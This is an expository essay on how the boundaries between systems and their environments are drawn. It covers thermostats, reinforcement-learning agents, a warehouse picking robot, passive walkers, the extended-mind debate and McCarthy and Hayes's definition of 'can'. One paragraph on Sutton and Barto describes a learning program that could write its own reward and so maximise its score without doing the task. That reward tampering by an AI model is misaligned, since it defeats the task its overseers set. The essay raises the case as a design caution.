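# Where a robot ends and its environment begins: system boundaries as conventions

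## Systems, environments, inputs and outputs

In engineering and computing, a system is a part of the world that someone singles out for description and whose state changes over time. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it or that it can affect, and its boundary is the division between the two. Robot builders, programmers and machine-learning researchers all draw such boundaries, often in different places on the same machine. Their choice affects what counts as the machine's action and whether a test score belongs to a program or to the equipment around it. Many writers on systems hold that boundaries are conventional, meaning that people choose them for a purpose from several admissible options, and the facts alone do not settle the choice.

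The idea that people choose a system's boundary is old. The physicist J. W. Gibbs defined a system as any part of the material world that people mentally set apart in order to discuss how it changes under various conditions; Principia Cybernetica Web's *System* reproduces his definition. SEBoK, the systems engineers' reference work, still uses Peter Checkland's definition of a boundary as a distinction that an observer makes, in *System Boundary (glossary)* (2025). Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, gave the example of a house. An architect may treat the house, with its wiring, heating and water, as one large system. A mechanical engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment. For a social psychologist, the system is the family that lives there, and none of the three is mistaken about the house.

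### A picking robot

A robot that picks goods in a warehouse has a camera above the bins, an arm with a gripper, a motor controller, and an onboard computer that runs a planning program. A language model on a remote server reads each customer's order and sends the planning program a short instruction, such as to take one blue bottle from the third bin. The planning program finds the bottle in the camera image and works out a path for the arm, and the motor controller turns the path into voltages at each joint.

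Suppose the system is the machinery on the warehouse floor, without the server. Its inputs are the signals that enter across the boundary: light through the lens, current from the wall socket, instructions from the language model, and the pull of the bottle on the gripper. Its outputs are the signals that leave, such as the force on the bottle and the reports sent to the server. Inputs and outputs together make up the interface. Whether a signal is an input or an output depends on where the boundary is drawn. The instruction about the blue bottle is an output of the language model and an input to the robot, but if the boundary also encloses the server, the instruction is internal to the system and is neither.

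The state of a system is the information that, together with its future inputs, determines its future behaviour or the probabilities of that behaviour. Teaching notes from Purdue University give the example of a capacitor, whose present voltage and future current determine every later voltage, regardless of how it was charged. The picking robot's state includes the angles and speeds of its joints, whatever the gripper holds, and the plan in the computer's memory. It excludes the colour of the paint, unless someone is studying how the paint wears. More generally, Ackoff noted that a system has an unlimited number of properties, and which of them count as its state depends on the purpose of the research.

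An open system exchanges matter, energy or information with its environment, and a closed system exchanges nothing. In *Systems Engineering and System Definitions*, Sillitto, Martin and colleagues (2019) adopt these usual definitions from the systems literature for the International Council on Systems Engineering. They warn that the terms have different meanings in thermodynamics, where a "closed" system exchanges no matter but can exchange energy, and a system that exchanges nothing is "isolated". They hold that every physical system of interest to systems engineers is open, though an engineer may treat one as closed for convenience when nothing important crosses the boundary. The picking robot is open because it draws power from the mains.

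### The update rule

Two formulas cover any system that changes in steps. Write x(t) for the state at step t, u(t) for the input and y(t) for the output. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

The function f gives the next state from the current state and the input, and g gives the output from the state. If the transitions are random, f gives the probabilities of the possible next states.

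A thermostat is simple enough to work through by hand. If the thermostat alone is the system, its state is the position of a relay, on or off, its input is the room temperature, and its output is the signal to the furnace. The rule f turns the relay on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The rule g makes the furnace signal match the relay. Suppose the relay starts on and the thermometer reads 20.0, 21.5 and then 20.0 °C again.

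| Step | Present state | Input | Next state | Furnace signal after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 20.0 °C | on | burn |
| 2 | on | 21.5 °C | off | stop |
| 3 | off | 20.0 °C | off | stop |

The input is the same at steps 1 and 3, but the furnace burns after only one of them because the state differs. The state records the one fact about the past that still affects what the furnace does.

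Now move the boundary outward until it takes in the furnace and the room. Suppose that at each step the relay moves first, and that the room then warms by 1.5 degrees if the furnace burns and cools by 1.5 degrees if it does not. The state of this larger system is a pair, relay and temperature, and it runs

(on, 20.0) → (on, 21.5) → (off, 20.0) → (off, 18.5) → (on, 20.0)

and so round again. The input u has dropped out of the formula. On this description the larger system is closed, which takes some idealising, because a real furnace draws gas and a real room loses heat to the street.

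The temperature was an input in the table and is now part of the state. Ackoff noticed that room temperature can count as part of a heating system or as part of its environment. In a control textbook, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the house is the process under control and room temperature is its output. So the same thermometer reading can be an input, an output or a piece of state. Its role is boundary-dependent, meaning that it changes when someone moves the boundary, even though the physical process stays the same. The temperatures themselves are boundary-invariant, since they remain 20.0, 21.5 and 20.0 wherever the boundary is drawn.

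### The loop of agent and environment

A thermostat and its room, each taking the other's output as input, have the same basic structure as the agent and environment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the numerical rewards that follow its choices. The standard account is in Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The agent is a system described as choosing its outputs based on its inputs to reach a goal, and the environment is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new observation. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

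The agent and its environment are two systems, each of which takes the other's outputs as its inputs. The agent receives observations and rewards and outputs actions, and its state is its memory and whatever it has learned so far. The environment's state, for a picking task, would be the positions of the joints, bins and bottles. Sutton and Barto write the environment's update rule as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. This is a probabilistic version of the function f. They call the signal that reaches the agent a "state" rather than an observation because they assume that it includes everything about the past that affects the future. A camera over a bin seldom captures that much, since one bottle can hide another.

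In Sutton and Barto's example of a pick-and-place arm, the actions might be the voltages at each joint, the observations might be the latest joint angles and velocities, and the reward might be +1 for each object the arm picks up and places, less a small amount for jerky movement. Control engineers already used the terms controller, plant (the thing under control) and control signal for the same loop, but Sutton and Barto say they preferred agent, environment and action because more readers would understand them. Their textbook's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it, so a robot's own motors are usually part of the environment.

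### Five boundaries for one robot

Five people with business in the warehouse might each bound the picking robot differently.

1. The repair technician draws the line around the hardware on the floor: camera, arm, motor controller and onboard computer. These are the parts a technician can unscrew and replace. The server is somebody else's job.
2. The control engineer puts only the motor controller inside. Target angles and sensor readings come in, voltages go out, and the arm is the plant.
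3. The machine-learning researcher takes the planning program and the language model together, because training can change both. Camera and arm fall outside. This system occupies two buildings, so its boundary is not a surface that anyone could paint.
4. The safety inspector includes the robot, its fence, its emergency stop and the people who reach into the bins. It takes an arm and a person to make an injury, and a boundary around the arm alone leaves half of the hazard undescribed.
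5. The buyer includes everything the price covers, from the hardware to the server subscription and the maintenance contract. Orders go in and picked goods come out.

Other systems can also be bounded in several ways. University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* (2011) lists a similar series for a cash machine: the machine alone, the machine with its customer, the machine with the bank's local database, and the machine with the bank's national network. The five people do not disagree with each other, so a technician who learns where the buyer draws the robot's boundary has no reason to retract their own.

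A system boundary can be badly chosen even though it is a convention. Course material from the Open University describes developers who treated their product as a piece of software, when a broader boundary would have included the consultancy that customers needed to use it. A boundary is easy to redraw early in a project, but hard and expensive to move once the design and investment depend on it. A buyer who discovers after signing that the purchase did not include the language model has much the same problem.

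Two writers on planning, C. West Churchman and Ulrich, add that boundary choices carry value judgements. Churchman's conditions for a purposeful system include, in the Open University's summary, a client whose interests the system serves. Ulrich argues in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* that a boundary determines which facts and values count as relevant. If the buyer's boundary leaves out the warehouse staff, the measure of success also leaves out their sore backs, and on Ulrich's view no method can certify that boundary as the right one.

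### Three things "conventional" can mean

Someone who says that the picking robot's boundary is conventional may be making any of three claims:

- Several boundaries are admissible.
- The facts do not single one out.
- Any boundary is as good as any other.

The serious claims about where a robot ends are that several boundaries are admissible and that the facts do not single one out. People often misread these claims to mean that any boundary is as good as any other.

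The five people in the warehouse show that several boundaries are admissible, but one of these could still be the robot's real boundary and the others conveniences. The stronger claim is that the facts do not single one out. On this view, even a complete description of every bolt, wire and message in the warehouse would not identify the system, and somebody would still have to bring a purpose to it. *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, by Adcock, Wells and colleagues, comes close to this position. It says that identifying the system is ultimately the observer's choice, but also that cohesive interactions among parts "suggest" a boundary. The dispute is over how strong such a suggestion can become, and the warehouse example does not settle it.

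Neither claim implies that the robot is imaginary. Sillitto and colleagues describe a constructivist view on which systems do not exist independently of the human mind. Ackoff held the milder view that concrete systems are objective things, and that the researcher's interests dictate only which elements go into the system and which into the environment. The argument about boundaries requires only the milder view, which is much easier to defend.

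Not every boundary will do, because some leave the system without an update rule. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) imagines an experimenter who draws a 40-centimetre pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°, so 10° seems to lead to −24°. But when the experimenter releases the pendulum from rest at 10°, it stands at 3° a quarter of a second later. The same state has had two different successors, so a system consisting of the angle alone has no update rule. Adding the angular velocity to the list of variables gives the system one, but adding the mass of the bob does not.

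The heated room behaves the same way. Someone who recorded only its temperature would see 20.0 °C followed once by 21.5 and once by 18.5, and would find no rule until they also recorded the state of the relay. Ashby concluded that only certain sets of variables yield a rule of this kind, and that finding them can be a scientific achievement. For example, the behaviour of rats on different diets seemed to follow no rule until Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins.

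The angle alone could still be a system if the velocity were an input from outside, and so could the temperature alone, with the relay's position as its input. That second system is just the room. But this does not mean that any description will do. People have a good deal of freedom in where they draw the boundary, but once they have drawn it, the facts determine which signals must cross it, and a description that omits one of them will predict badly. A control engineer can leave the arm outside the system but still has to account for the sensor readings that come back from it.

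## Where a robot ends: body, motors, sensors and tools

Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the picking robot's motors are outside the agent because it cannot change them arbitrarily. Most people would still call the motors part of the robot, since they sit inside its arm. How the rule classifies them depends heavily on what "arbitrarily" means.

Suppose the agent is a learning program that outputs voltages for the joints. At each step it can choose any voltage on its list, and nothing in the warehouse can change that choice. But 12 volts will move a joint less far than usual if the gearbox is cold or the gripper is holding a heavy bottle. Because the program controls the choice completely and the joint's movement only partly, the choice is the agent's action, and the motor, gearbox and linkage belong to the environment.

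The sensors are outside the agent for the same reason. The program can swing the arm in front of the camera, but it cannot make the camera show a bottle in an empty bin. If it could set its own readings to any value, they would carry no information about the bins. Sutton and Barto also count the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of people and animals as part of the environment. By their rule, an agent's boundary usually lies some way inside the skin or the casing.

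Sutton and Barto place reward outside the agent, even though the program that computes it may run on the same onboard computer. Reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. If a picking program could write its own reward, it would get the best possible score by writing a large number, without touching a bottle. Drawing this boundary in a diagram doesn't enforce it, so if the two programs share memory, an engineer still has to make sure that the agent cannot write to the part the reward program uses.

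The boundary is the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. The planning program may contain an exact model of the arm, with the length of every link, but the arm is still outside the program. Sutton and Barto compare this to Rubik's cube, since someone can know exactly how the cube works and still be unable to solve it.

Taken literally, the rule would put too much outside the agent. A learning program cannot rewrite its own learning rule at will, or the processor it runs on, so only its choice of action would be left inside. Sutton and Barto presumably do not mean this, since they start by defining the agent as the learner and decision maker. Their rule sorts the things around a learner once someone has picked the learner out. According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), an embodied agent's sensors, actuators and policy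 (the rule by which it chooses its actions) are part of the environment's state. Many simulated agents have a policy that nothing in the simulated world can affect, but a forklift could crush the picking robot's computer and destroy the policy with it.

### Several agents in one robot

What an agent controls depends on what its actions are, so nobody can apply the rule before choosing those actions. Sutton and Barto accept this, writing that in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards determines both the decision-making task and the boundary. We can therefore use the rule to check a proposed boundary, but not to find one.

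In one exercise, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the line between agent and environment when someone drives a car. The actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, the torques of the tyres on the road, twitches of the driver's muscles, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free, and leave the answer to the reader. The control rule narrows the choice a little. Tyre torque is a poor candidate on icy roads, because the driver cannot produce whatever torque they like. But a driver can choose a destination in any weather and can nearly always turn the wheel, so the rule still allows at least two of the options.

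Several agents can also share one machine, each with its own boundary. In another of the textbook's examples, a mobile robot collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its learning agent receives only the battery level, high or low, and chooses between searching for a can, waiting for someone to bring one, and going back to recharge. The battery is outside this agent, and so are the robot's systems for navigating and for moving its arm. If a second agent controlled the arm, the first agent's decision to search would be part of the state that the second agent responds to.

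The picking robot can be divided in the same way. The language model can be one agent, whose actions are instructions, and the planning program another, whose actions are paths for the arm. Each program is then part of the other's environment, and this division doesn't require deciding which of them is the robot's real agent.

In recent robots, the agent often works only at the upper level. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), the agent acts by calling 11 software tools for navigation, perception, manipulation, communication and ending the task. Its environment includes the simulated physics and a simulated user's replies. A short memory and a record of the previous action are part of the agent, because the agent maintains them.

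### Casing, design and digital signals

Other people in the warehouse might use other tests of where the robot ends. The most obvious test is whether a part is inside the casing. A designer might include whatever they are free to change. An electronics engineer might draw the line at the converters that turn light and joint angles into numbers, and numbers back into currents. The table shows how these tests and the control rule apply to parts of the picking robot, with the planning program as the agent and on the assumption that the warehouse rents the language model from another company.

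| Part | Control rule | Casing | Designer may alter it | Digital signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning program | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Language model on the server | outside | outside | outside | inside |
| Motor controller's program | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| Program that computes the reward | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| Arm and gripper | outside | inside | inside | outside |
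| Bottle in the gripper | outside | outside | outside | outside |

The four tests agree only about the planning program and the bottle. The table leaves out the camera because it hangs above the bins on its own bracket, and the robot has no single casing that the camera could be inside or outside.

The disagreement matters when, for example, the planning program sends a path that requires the elbow to turn at 120 degrees a second, but the motor controller's program limits it to 90. For the planning program, the limit is part of the environment, like the weight of the bottle, and training will favour paths that stay below it. A buyer who treats the casing as the robot's boundary will say the robot is slow. The designer can raise the limit. The electronics engineer will look for the fault in software and find it there, whereas a stiff gearbox would have been outside the engineer's boundary.

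Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) start from what an agent can change, as Sutton and Barto do, but reach nearly the opposite result. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* defines an embodied agent as a large general-purpose model, the harness around it, and a body. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and memory and determines when to call it. The body includes the sensors, the motors, any hand-held tools, and the low-level controllers that come with the robot. They argue that all of this belongs to the agent because the agent can change it, for example by choosing a different gripper for a task. The model belongs to the agent even if it runs in the cloud. The objects the robot handles and the people around it are part of the environment.

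Sutton and Barto place the motors outside the agent and Dong and colleagues place them inside it, but they do not disagree about any fact. For Sutton and Barto, the boundary depends on what the agent can set at will from one step to the next, and for Dong and colleagues it depends on what the agent can redesign from one round of development to the next. For example, a robot can use the same gripper for every pick on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. *Physical AI* (2026) also treats the body as part of a physical agent's "operational boundary", because the agent senses and acts through it.

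### A walker with no controller

The control rule assumes that there is a controller. In *Passive Dynamic Walking*, McGeer (1990) described two-legged machines that walk without one. They have no motors, sensors or computers. Someone starts the machine by hand at the top of a gentle ramp, and after a few steps it settles into a steady walk.

McGeer's explanation begins with a wagon wheel without a rim. The wheel rolls from spoke to spoke and loses some speed each time a spoke hits the ground, so on a level floor it soon stops. On a slope, gravity restores the lost speed, and the wheel settles at a pace where gains and losses balance. A walker needs only two spokes, its legs. While one leg carries the weight, the other swings forward like a pendulum in time to become the next spoke. The length of the legs and the distribution of their mass set the timing, which a program would do in the picking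 robot's arm.

The walker has an update rule like any other system. Its state at the start of a step is the angle of its legs and the speed at which each is turning, and the mechanics of falling and swinging determine its state at the start of the next step. The rule includes no signal from a controller, yet the walker still corrects small errors. McGeer calculated that on a 2.5% slope, a disturbance to the walker's speed shrinks to about 70% of its size with each step, so less than a fifth remains after five steps.

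McGeer's machine could not fall sideways, because it had four legs that moved in pairs. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, built one with only two. It is 85 cm tall, weighs 4.8 kg, and walks at 0.51 metres per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees. Gravity is its only source of power, and the amount follows from those figures:

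power = mass × gravity × speed × sine of the slope = 4.8 × 9.8 × 0.51 × 0.054 ≈ 1.3 watts

An early version twisted to the side as its legs swung. Collins and colleagues fixed each arm to the opposite leg, so that the swing of the arms cancelled most of the twist. A conventional robot might instead have sensed the twist and corrected it with a motor.

Under the control rule, the whole walker is environment, which is reasonable because nothing in it chooses between actions. But the machine walks with nothing on the agent's side, so the line between agent and environment cannot also separate what deserves credit for the walking from what does not.

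In *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, Martin objects that reinforcement learning counts whatever a body does through its own dynamics as part of the environment. Martin calls such movement "morphological action", meaning action that comes from the body's shape and materials, and notes that it can continue when the learning system is off. It is fair to credit the body with this movement, but "action" is too strong a word for what the passive walker does. Martin says a rock is not an agent because it cannot sense the world or accomplish anything by itself, and the walker cannot sense the world either.

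Most walking robots do need a controller. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, call the passive walker a case of behaviour without a "brain", but they add that animals and robots can solve few of their problems this way. But a body that nearly walks by itself leaves the controller little to do. A passive walker can manage level ground with a few motors and sensors and a simple reflex-like controller. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* reports that the mechanical design of another powered version made it relatively easy to write controllers for flat ground and even a small uphill slope. Someone who read only those controllers would underestimate how hard walking is.

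The body also affects how much energy walking takes. In *The Active Body*, the philosopher Andy Clark compares robots by the energy they need to carry a unit of weight a unit of distance. Honda's humanoid Asimo, which controls the angle of each joint precisely, needs about 3.2. A powered robot based on the passive walkers needs about 0.2, about the same as a person. Clark also describes a running robot called Puppy, whose aluminium feet slip slightly on most surfaces. When rubber pads reduced the slipping, Puppy began to fall over.

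In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploits Passive Body Dynamics for High-Performance Biped Robot Locomotion*, Kamimura, Washiyama and Sano (2026) simulated two robots of the same shape and weight. One had springs, and an outside force could easily move its joints. The other had stiff, highly geared motors like those of an ordinary humanoid. Both learned to walk and run with the same learning algorithm, reward and settings, and both ended close to the maximum reward, but their motors did very different amounts of work in 25 seconds.

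| | Robot with springs | Robot with stiff motors |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 17.0 kJ | 63.6 kJ |
| Running | 16.5 kJ | 154.9 kJ |

The robot with springs also walked and ran down slopes about as well as on the level, although it had trained only on level ground. The stiff robot sometimes went backwards. Neither did well uphill, and the robot with springs took longer to learn. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the springs, because the two robots also had different motors and different lists of possible actions. It still shows how a score can hide differences between bodies. The reward did not count energy use, so anyone who ranked the two learned controllers by reward would call them equal.

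Crediting a walk to the controller alone is therefore a mistake. An experiment can compare how well a robot walks with different controllers on the same body, or with different bodies under the same controller. Puppy's rubber pads, for example, changed only the body. Neither comparison gives a fixed percentage of the walking that belongs to the program. The ground also matters, since a passive walker needs its slope.

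### Bohr's stick

People often feel as if a tool they are using were part of their body. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone feeling their way around a dark room with a stick. If they hold it loosely, they feel the stick in their hand, but if they hold it firmly, they stop noticing it and feel the wall at its tip. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use Bohr's stick to argue that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, Clark notes in *The Active Body* that someone signing their name normally pays no more attention to the pen than to their own hand.

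Part of the difference between a loose and a firm grip is mechanical, so it would also appear in a robot with no feelings. Suppose the picking robot uses a rod to reach the back of a bin. If the gripper is tight, the position of the wrist fixes the position of the tip. The rod adds no variables to the state, so an engineer can treat it as a long finger. If the gripper is slack, the rod swings, and the engineer also needs its angle and speed to predict where the tip will be.

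Engineers call this coupling, which is how strongly the behaviour of one part depends on the state of another. A tighter grip couples the rod's tip more strongly to the wrist. This makes it much more convenient to put the rod inside the boundary, though it does not determine where the boundary goes.

Under the control rule, both the rod and the gripper are outside the agent, however tight the grip. Dong and colleagues put hand-held tools inside the agent and handled objects outside it. This division is harder to apply when a robot picks up one bottle and uses it to push another into reach. The first bottle is a tool, and so part of the agent, while the robot pushes with it, but it is a handled object again once the robot drops it in the customer's box.

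### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimate that a player takes about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees mentally, but only about 300 to select the button and have the computer rotate it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Everyone would count this rotation as part of the player's thinking if it took place in the head, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude it because it takes place on a screen.

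Their best-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
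2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. It is available when the person needs it and, together with what they want, it explains what they do.
3. The address in the notebook plays this role for Otto.
4. Whether the information is inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in his notebook.

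Clark and Chalmers support step 3 with four facts about Otto. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he accepted it earlier, though they are not sure this last fact is necessary. They also imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains why he and Otto act differently.

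One objection is that Otto could lose the notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga could also lose her memory, through surgery or heavy drinking. Another objection is that Otto has to read the address, while Inga remembers it. They reply that this begs the question, because reading the notebook is perception of something outside Otto only if the notebook is outside Otto.

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that being coupled to a thing does not make something part of it. They open with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that the notebook is part of Otto's memory from the fact that Otto relies on it, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy.

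They are right that the inference is bad. The gripper and the bottle move together, but that does not make the bottle a robot part. Clark and Chalmers may not need the inference, though. In the five steps above, Otto's close coupling to the notebook is evidence for step 3, and the argument relies on step 2 for the rest. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. (Fred Adams is the one who wrote with Aizawa.) They do think the objection raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must engage in meaningful activity and take responsibility for it.

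One of Clark's own replies was that coupling shows which system a part belongs to. Dense two-way exchange is part of the reason the left and right halves of a brain count as components of one system. The Bounds of Cognition (2010), a blog on the dispute, answers that belonging to a system does not determine what kind of thing a part is. Otto's notebook could belong to his cognitive system and still be a mere tool. Clark's other reply, which The Bounds of Cognition also quotes, was that it hardly makes sense to ask whether a single part is "cognitive", because a neuron by itself is no more cognitive than a pencil.

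Adams and Aizawa's stronger objection is to step 2. They think a cognitive process must not only play the right role but also involve "non-derived content", which is meaning that does not come from social convention. The words "53rd Street" on a page mean what they do because people have agreed to use them that way, but Adams and Aizawa argue that Inga's memory does not get its meaning from an agreement. Clark objects that people can solve logic problems by picturing overlapping circles, and that the meaning of the overlap is conventional. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention explains what the circles mean on paper, but not how an image in someone's head comes to be about them.

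Adams and Aizawa say that current evidence supports their view, but allow that it could turn out to be wrong. They also admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017) lists the lack of such a theory and the coupling objection among the main criticisms of the extended mind. But the lack of a theory is a problem for both sides, because it leaves them with no agreed way to test step 2. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark described much of the exchange as a failure of communication, but also saw a couple of real disagreements.

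Both sides can accept that Otto and his notebook form a system in the engineer's sense. The words on the page are part of its state, and a model that omits them will sometimes wrongly predict which street Otto goes to. The dispute is about whether the whole system is a mind. The control rule does not help settle this. Taken literally, it makes Otto's notebook a better candidate for being part of the agent than Inga's memory, because Otto can write any address he likes in his notebook, while Inga cannot simply decide to remember that the museum is on 51st Street.

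### What the tests are for

Each of these tests for where a robot or a person ends answers a different practical question. A researcher can use the control rule to separate what a learning program can set directly from what it has to learn to deal with. The casing matters to someone who has to lift the robot or build a fence around it. A designer wants to know what they could improve, and an electronics engineer wants to know which signals a computer can record and replay exactly. Clark and Chalmers's conditions identify what Otto depends on. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings, for example by taking away Otto's notebook, may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

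Once someone has chosen a question about a robot's boundary, the answer is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether a screw is inside the housing or whether a program can set a joint angle at will. People go wrong when they use the answer to one question to settle another. For example, a researcher has good reason to put a robot's springs outside the agent, because the program cannot change them, but it would be a mistake to then credit the program with what the springs do.

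## How the place of the cut decides what a robot can do

Suppose the picking robot's elbow motor is fast enough to turn the joint at 120 degrees a second, but the motor controller's program limits it to 90. If someone asks whether the robot can turn its elbow at 120, it is fair to answer that the motor can and that the planning program cannot. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, defined "can" in a way that allows both answers and explains why they differ.

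They wanted to build a program that would decide what to do by working out what it could do. Such a program is deterministic, so it will do only one thing in any situation, yet it has to consider several actions as possible. Their definition of "can" had to allow for both.

### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes represent the world as a set of automata connected by signals. Each automaton is a system with its own update rule. One might be a person and another the room. McCarthy and Hayes thought this was impractical for describing people, since nobody knows anyone well enough to list their internal states, but adequate for defining "can".

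To find out what a part p can do, we disconnect every line that carries a signal out of p and feed in signals we choose instead, leaving the rest of the system and its starting state unchanged. If some sequence of these signals eventually makes a condition true, p can bring that condition about. McCarthy and Hayes write this as can(p, π, s), where π is the condition, such as "the box is under the bananas", and s is the starting situation. The signals p would have sent if its lines had stayed connected don't matter.

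The example has three parts, with states a1, a2 and a3, and three signals, s1, s2 and s3. Part 2 receives s1 from part 1 and s3 from part 3.

a1(t+1) = a1(t) + s2(t)

a2(t+1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2 × s3(t)

a3(t+1) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise a3(t) + 1

s1(t) = 2 if a1(t) = 0, otherwise 1

s2(t) = 1

s3(t) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise 1

With every part in state 0 at the start and every line connected, the system runs like this:

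| Step | a1 | a2 | a3 | s1 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Part 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and then climbs by 1 at every step, so it is never in state 1.

If we cut the line from part 1 and send a 1 at step 0 instead of a 2, the next state of part 2 is 0 + 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. So part 1 can put part 2 in state 1, although it never will, because its own rule makes it send a 2 whenever its state is 0. McCarthy (2000), who revised this part of the paper three decades later, took his four-year-old daughter's remark "I can, but I won't" as a motto.

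If we reconnect part 1 and cut the line from part 3, part 1 sends its 2 at step 0 as usual. The next state of part 2 is then 0 + 2 + 2 × s3, where s3 is the signal you send in place of part 3's. This is 2 if you send a 0 and 4 if you send a 1. Both are above 1, and the state of part 2 never decreases, so part 3 cannot put part 2 in state 1.

These results hold only if the counters use whole numbers that can keep growing. If the counters went from 3 back to 0, part 2 would pass through 2, 3, 0 and 1 without any help. The results also depend on which signals each line can carry. If the line from part 3 could carry −1, sending −1 and then 0 would keep part 2 at 0 for one step and then let it reach 1. Determining what a part can do therefore requires knowing both where its boundary is and which signals it might send.

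McCarthy and Hayes use the same cut to define causes. A part caused a condition if changing the part's output would have prevented the condition. By this definition, part 1 caused part 2 to be in state 2 at step 1. To analyze "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", they imagine cutting the system where the nerves leave the speaker's head and sending the signals for striking the match. Whether the match lights then depends on whether it was wet. They thought a program would need sentences like the one about the match to learn from its mistakes.

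### When signals arrive from outside

The three parts make up a closed system, but orders keep arriving at the warehouse. McCarthy and Hayes give two definitions of "can" for a system with outside inputs, can_a and can_b. Under can_a, a single fixed sequence of outputs has to achieve the goal whatever inputs arrive. Under can_b, the outputs may depend on the inputs that p receives, so p can achieve a goal if some automaton in its place would achieve it whatever arrived.

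Suppose a customer may order a blue bottle or a green one, and the box must contain only the bottle ordered. No fixed sequence of arm paths will fill both orders, so the planning program cannot fill the order under can_a. It can under can_b, because the language model's instruction specifies which colour to fetch. If someone unplugs the link to the server, the program cannot fill the order under either definition. A part's inputs therefore matter to can_b as much as its outputs do.

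McCarthy and Hayes did not know which definition was better, and McCarthy later thought both were likely to be useful. In *What robots can do*, Lin and Levesque studied a robot whose actions can include sensing, with yes-or-no results. They proved that such a robot can achieve any effectively achievable goal by running some program in one simple programming language.

The more recent *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) sets out an agent's options in a table, with a row for each possible act, a column for each possible state of the environment, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Each way of dividing the world into agent and environment gives a different table. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the matching definition of ability, under which an agent can ensure a result if at least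 one row has that result in every column. This ability is can_a if each row is a fixed sequence of outputs, and can_b if each row is a complete rule for responding to inputs.

In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The highway is fast in any weather. The seaside road makes the driver late in rain and has a good view only in sunshine. The driver can therefore ensure arriving on time but not a good view. Adding a country road that is fast and pretty in any weather lets the driver ensure both, with no change in driving skill.

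### The place and its occupant

Once someone has cut the lines out of p, nothing inside p affects what it can do under the definition. Engineers could replace the planning program with a much better one, or with one that does nothing, and by the definition p could still do the same things. McCarthy and Hayes accept that, on either of their definitions, what a part can do depends on its place in the system and not on the part itself, though they call this "somewhat counter-intuitive".

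Philosophers more often start with the agent when they define abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities wherever they are. In McCarthy and Hayes's sense of "can", by contrast, two programs with nothing in common have the same abilities if they are connected to the same arm.

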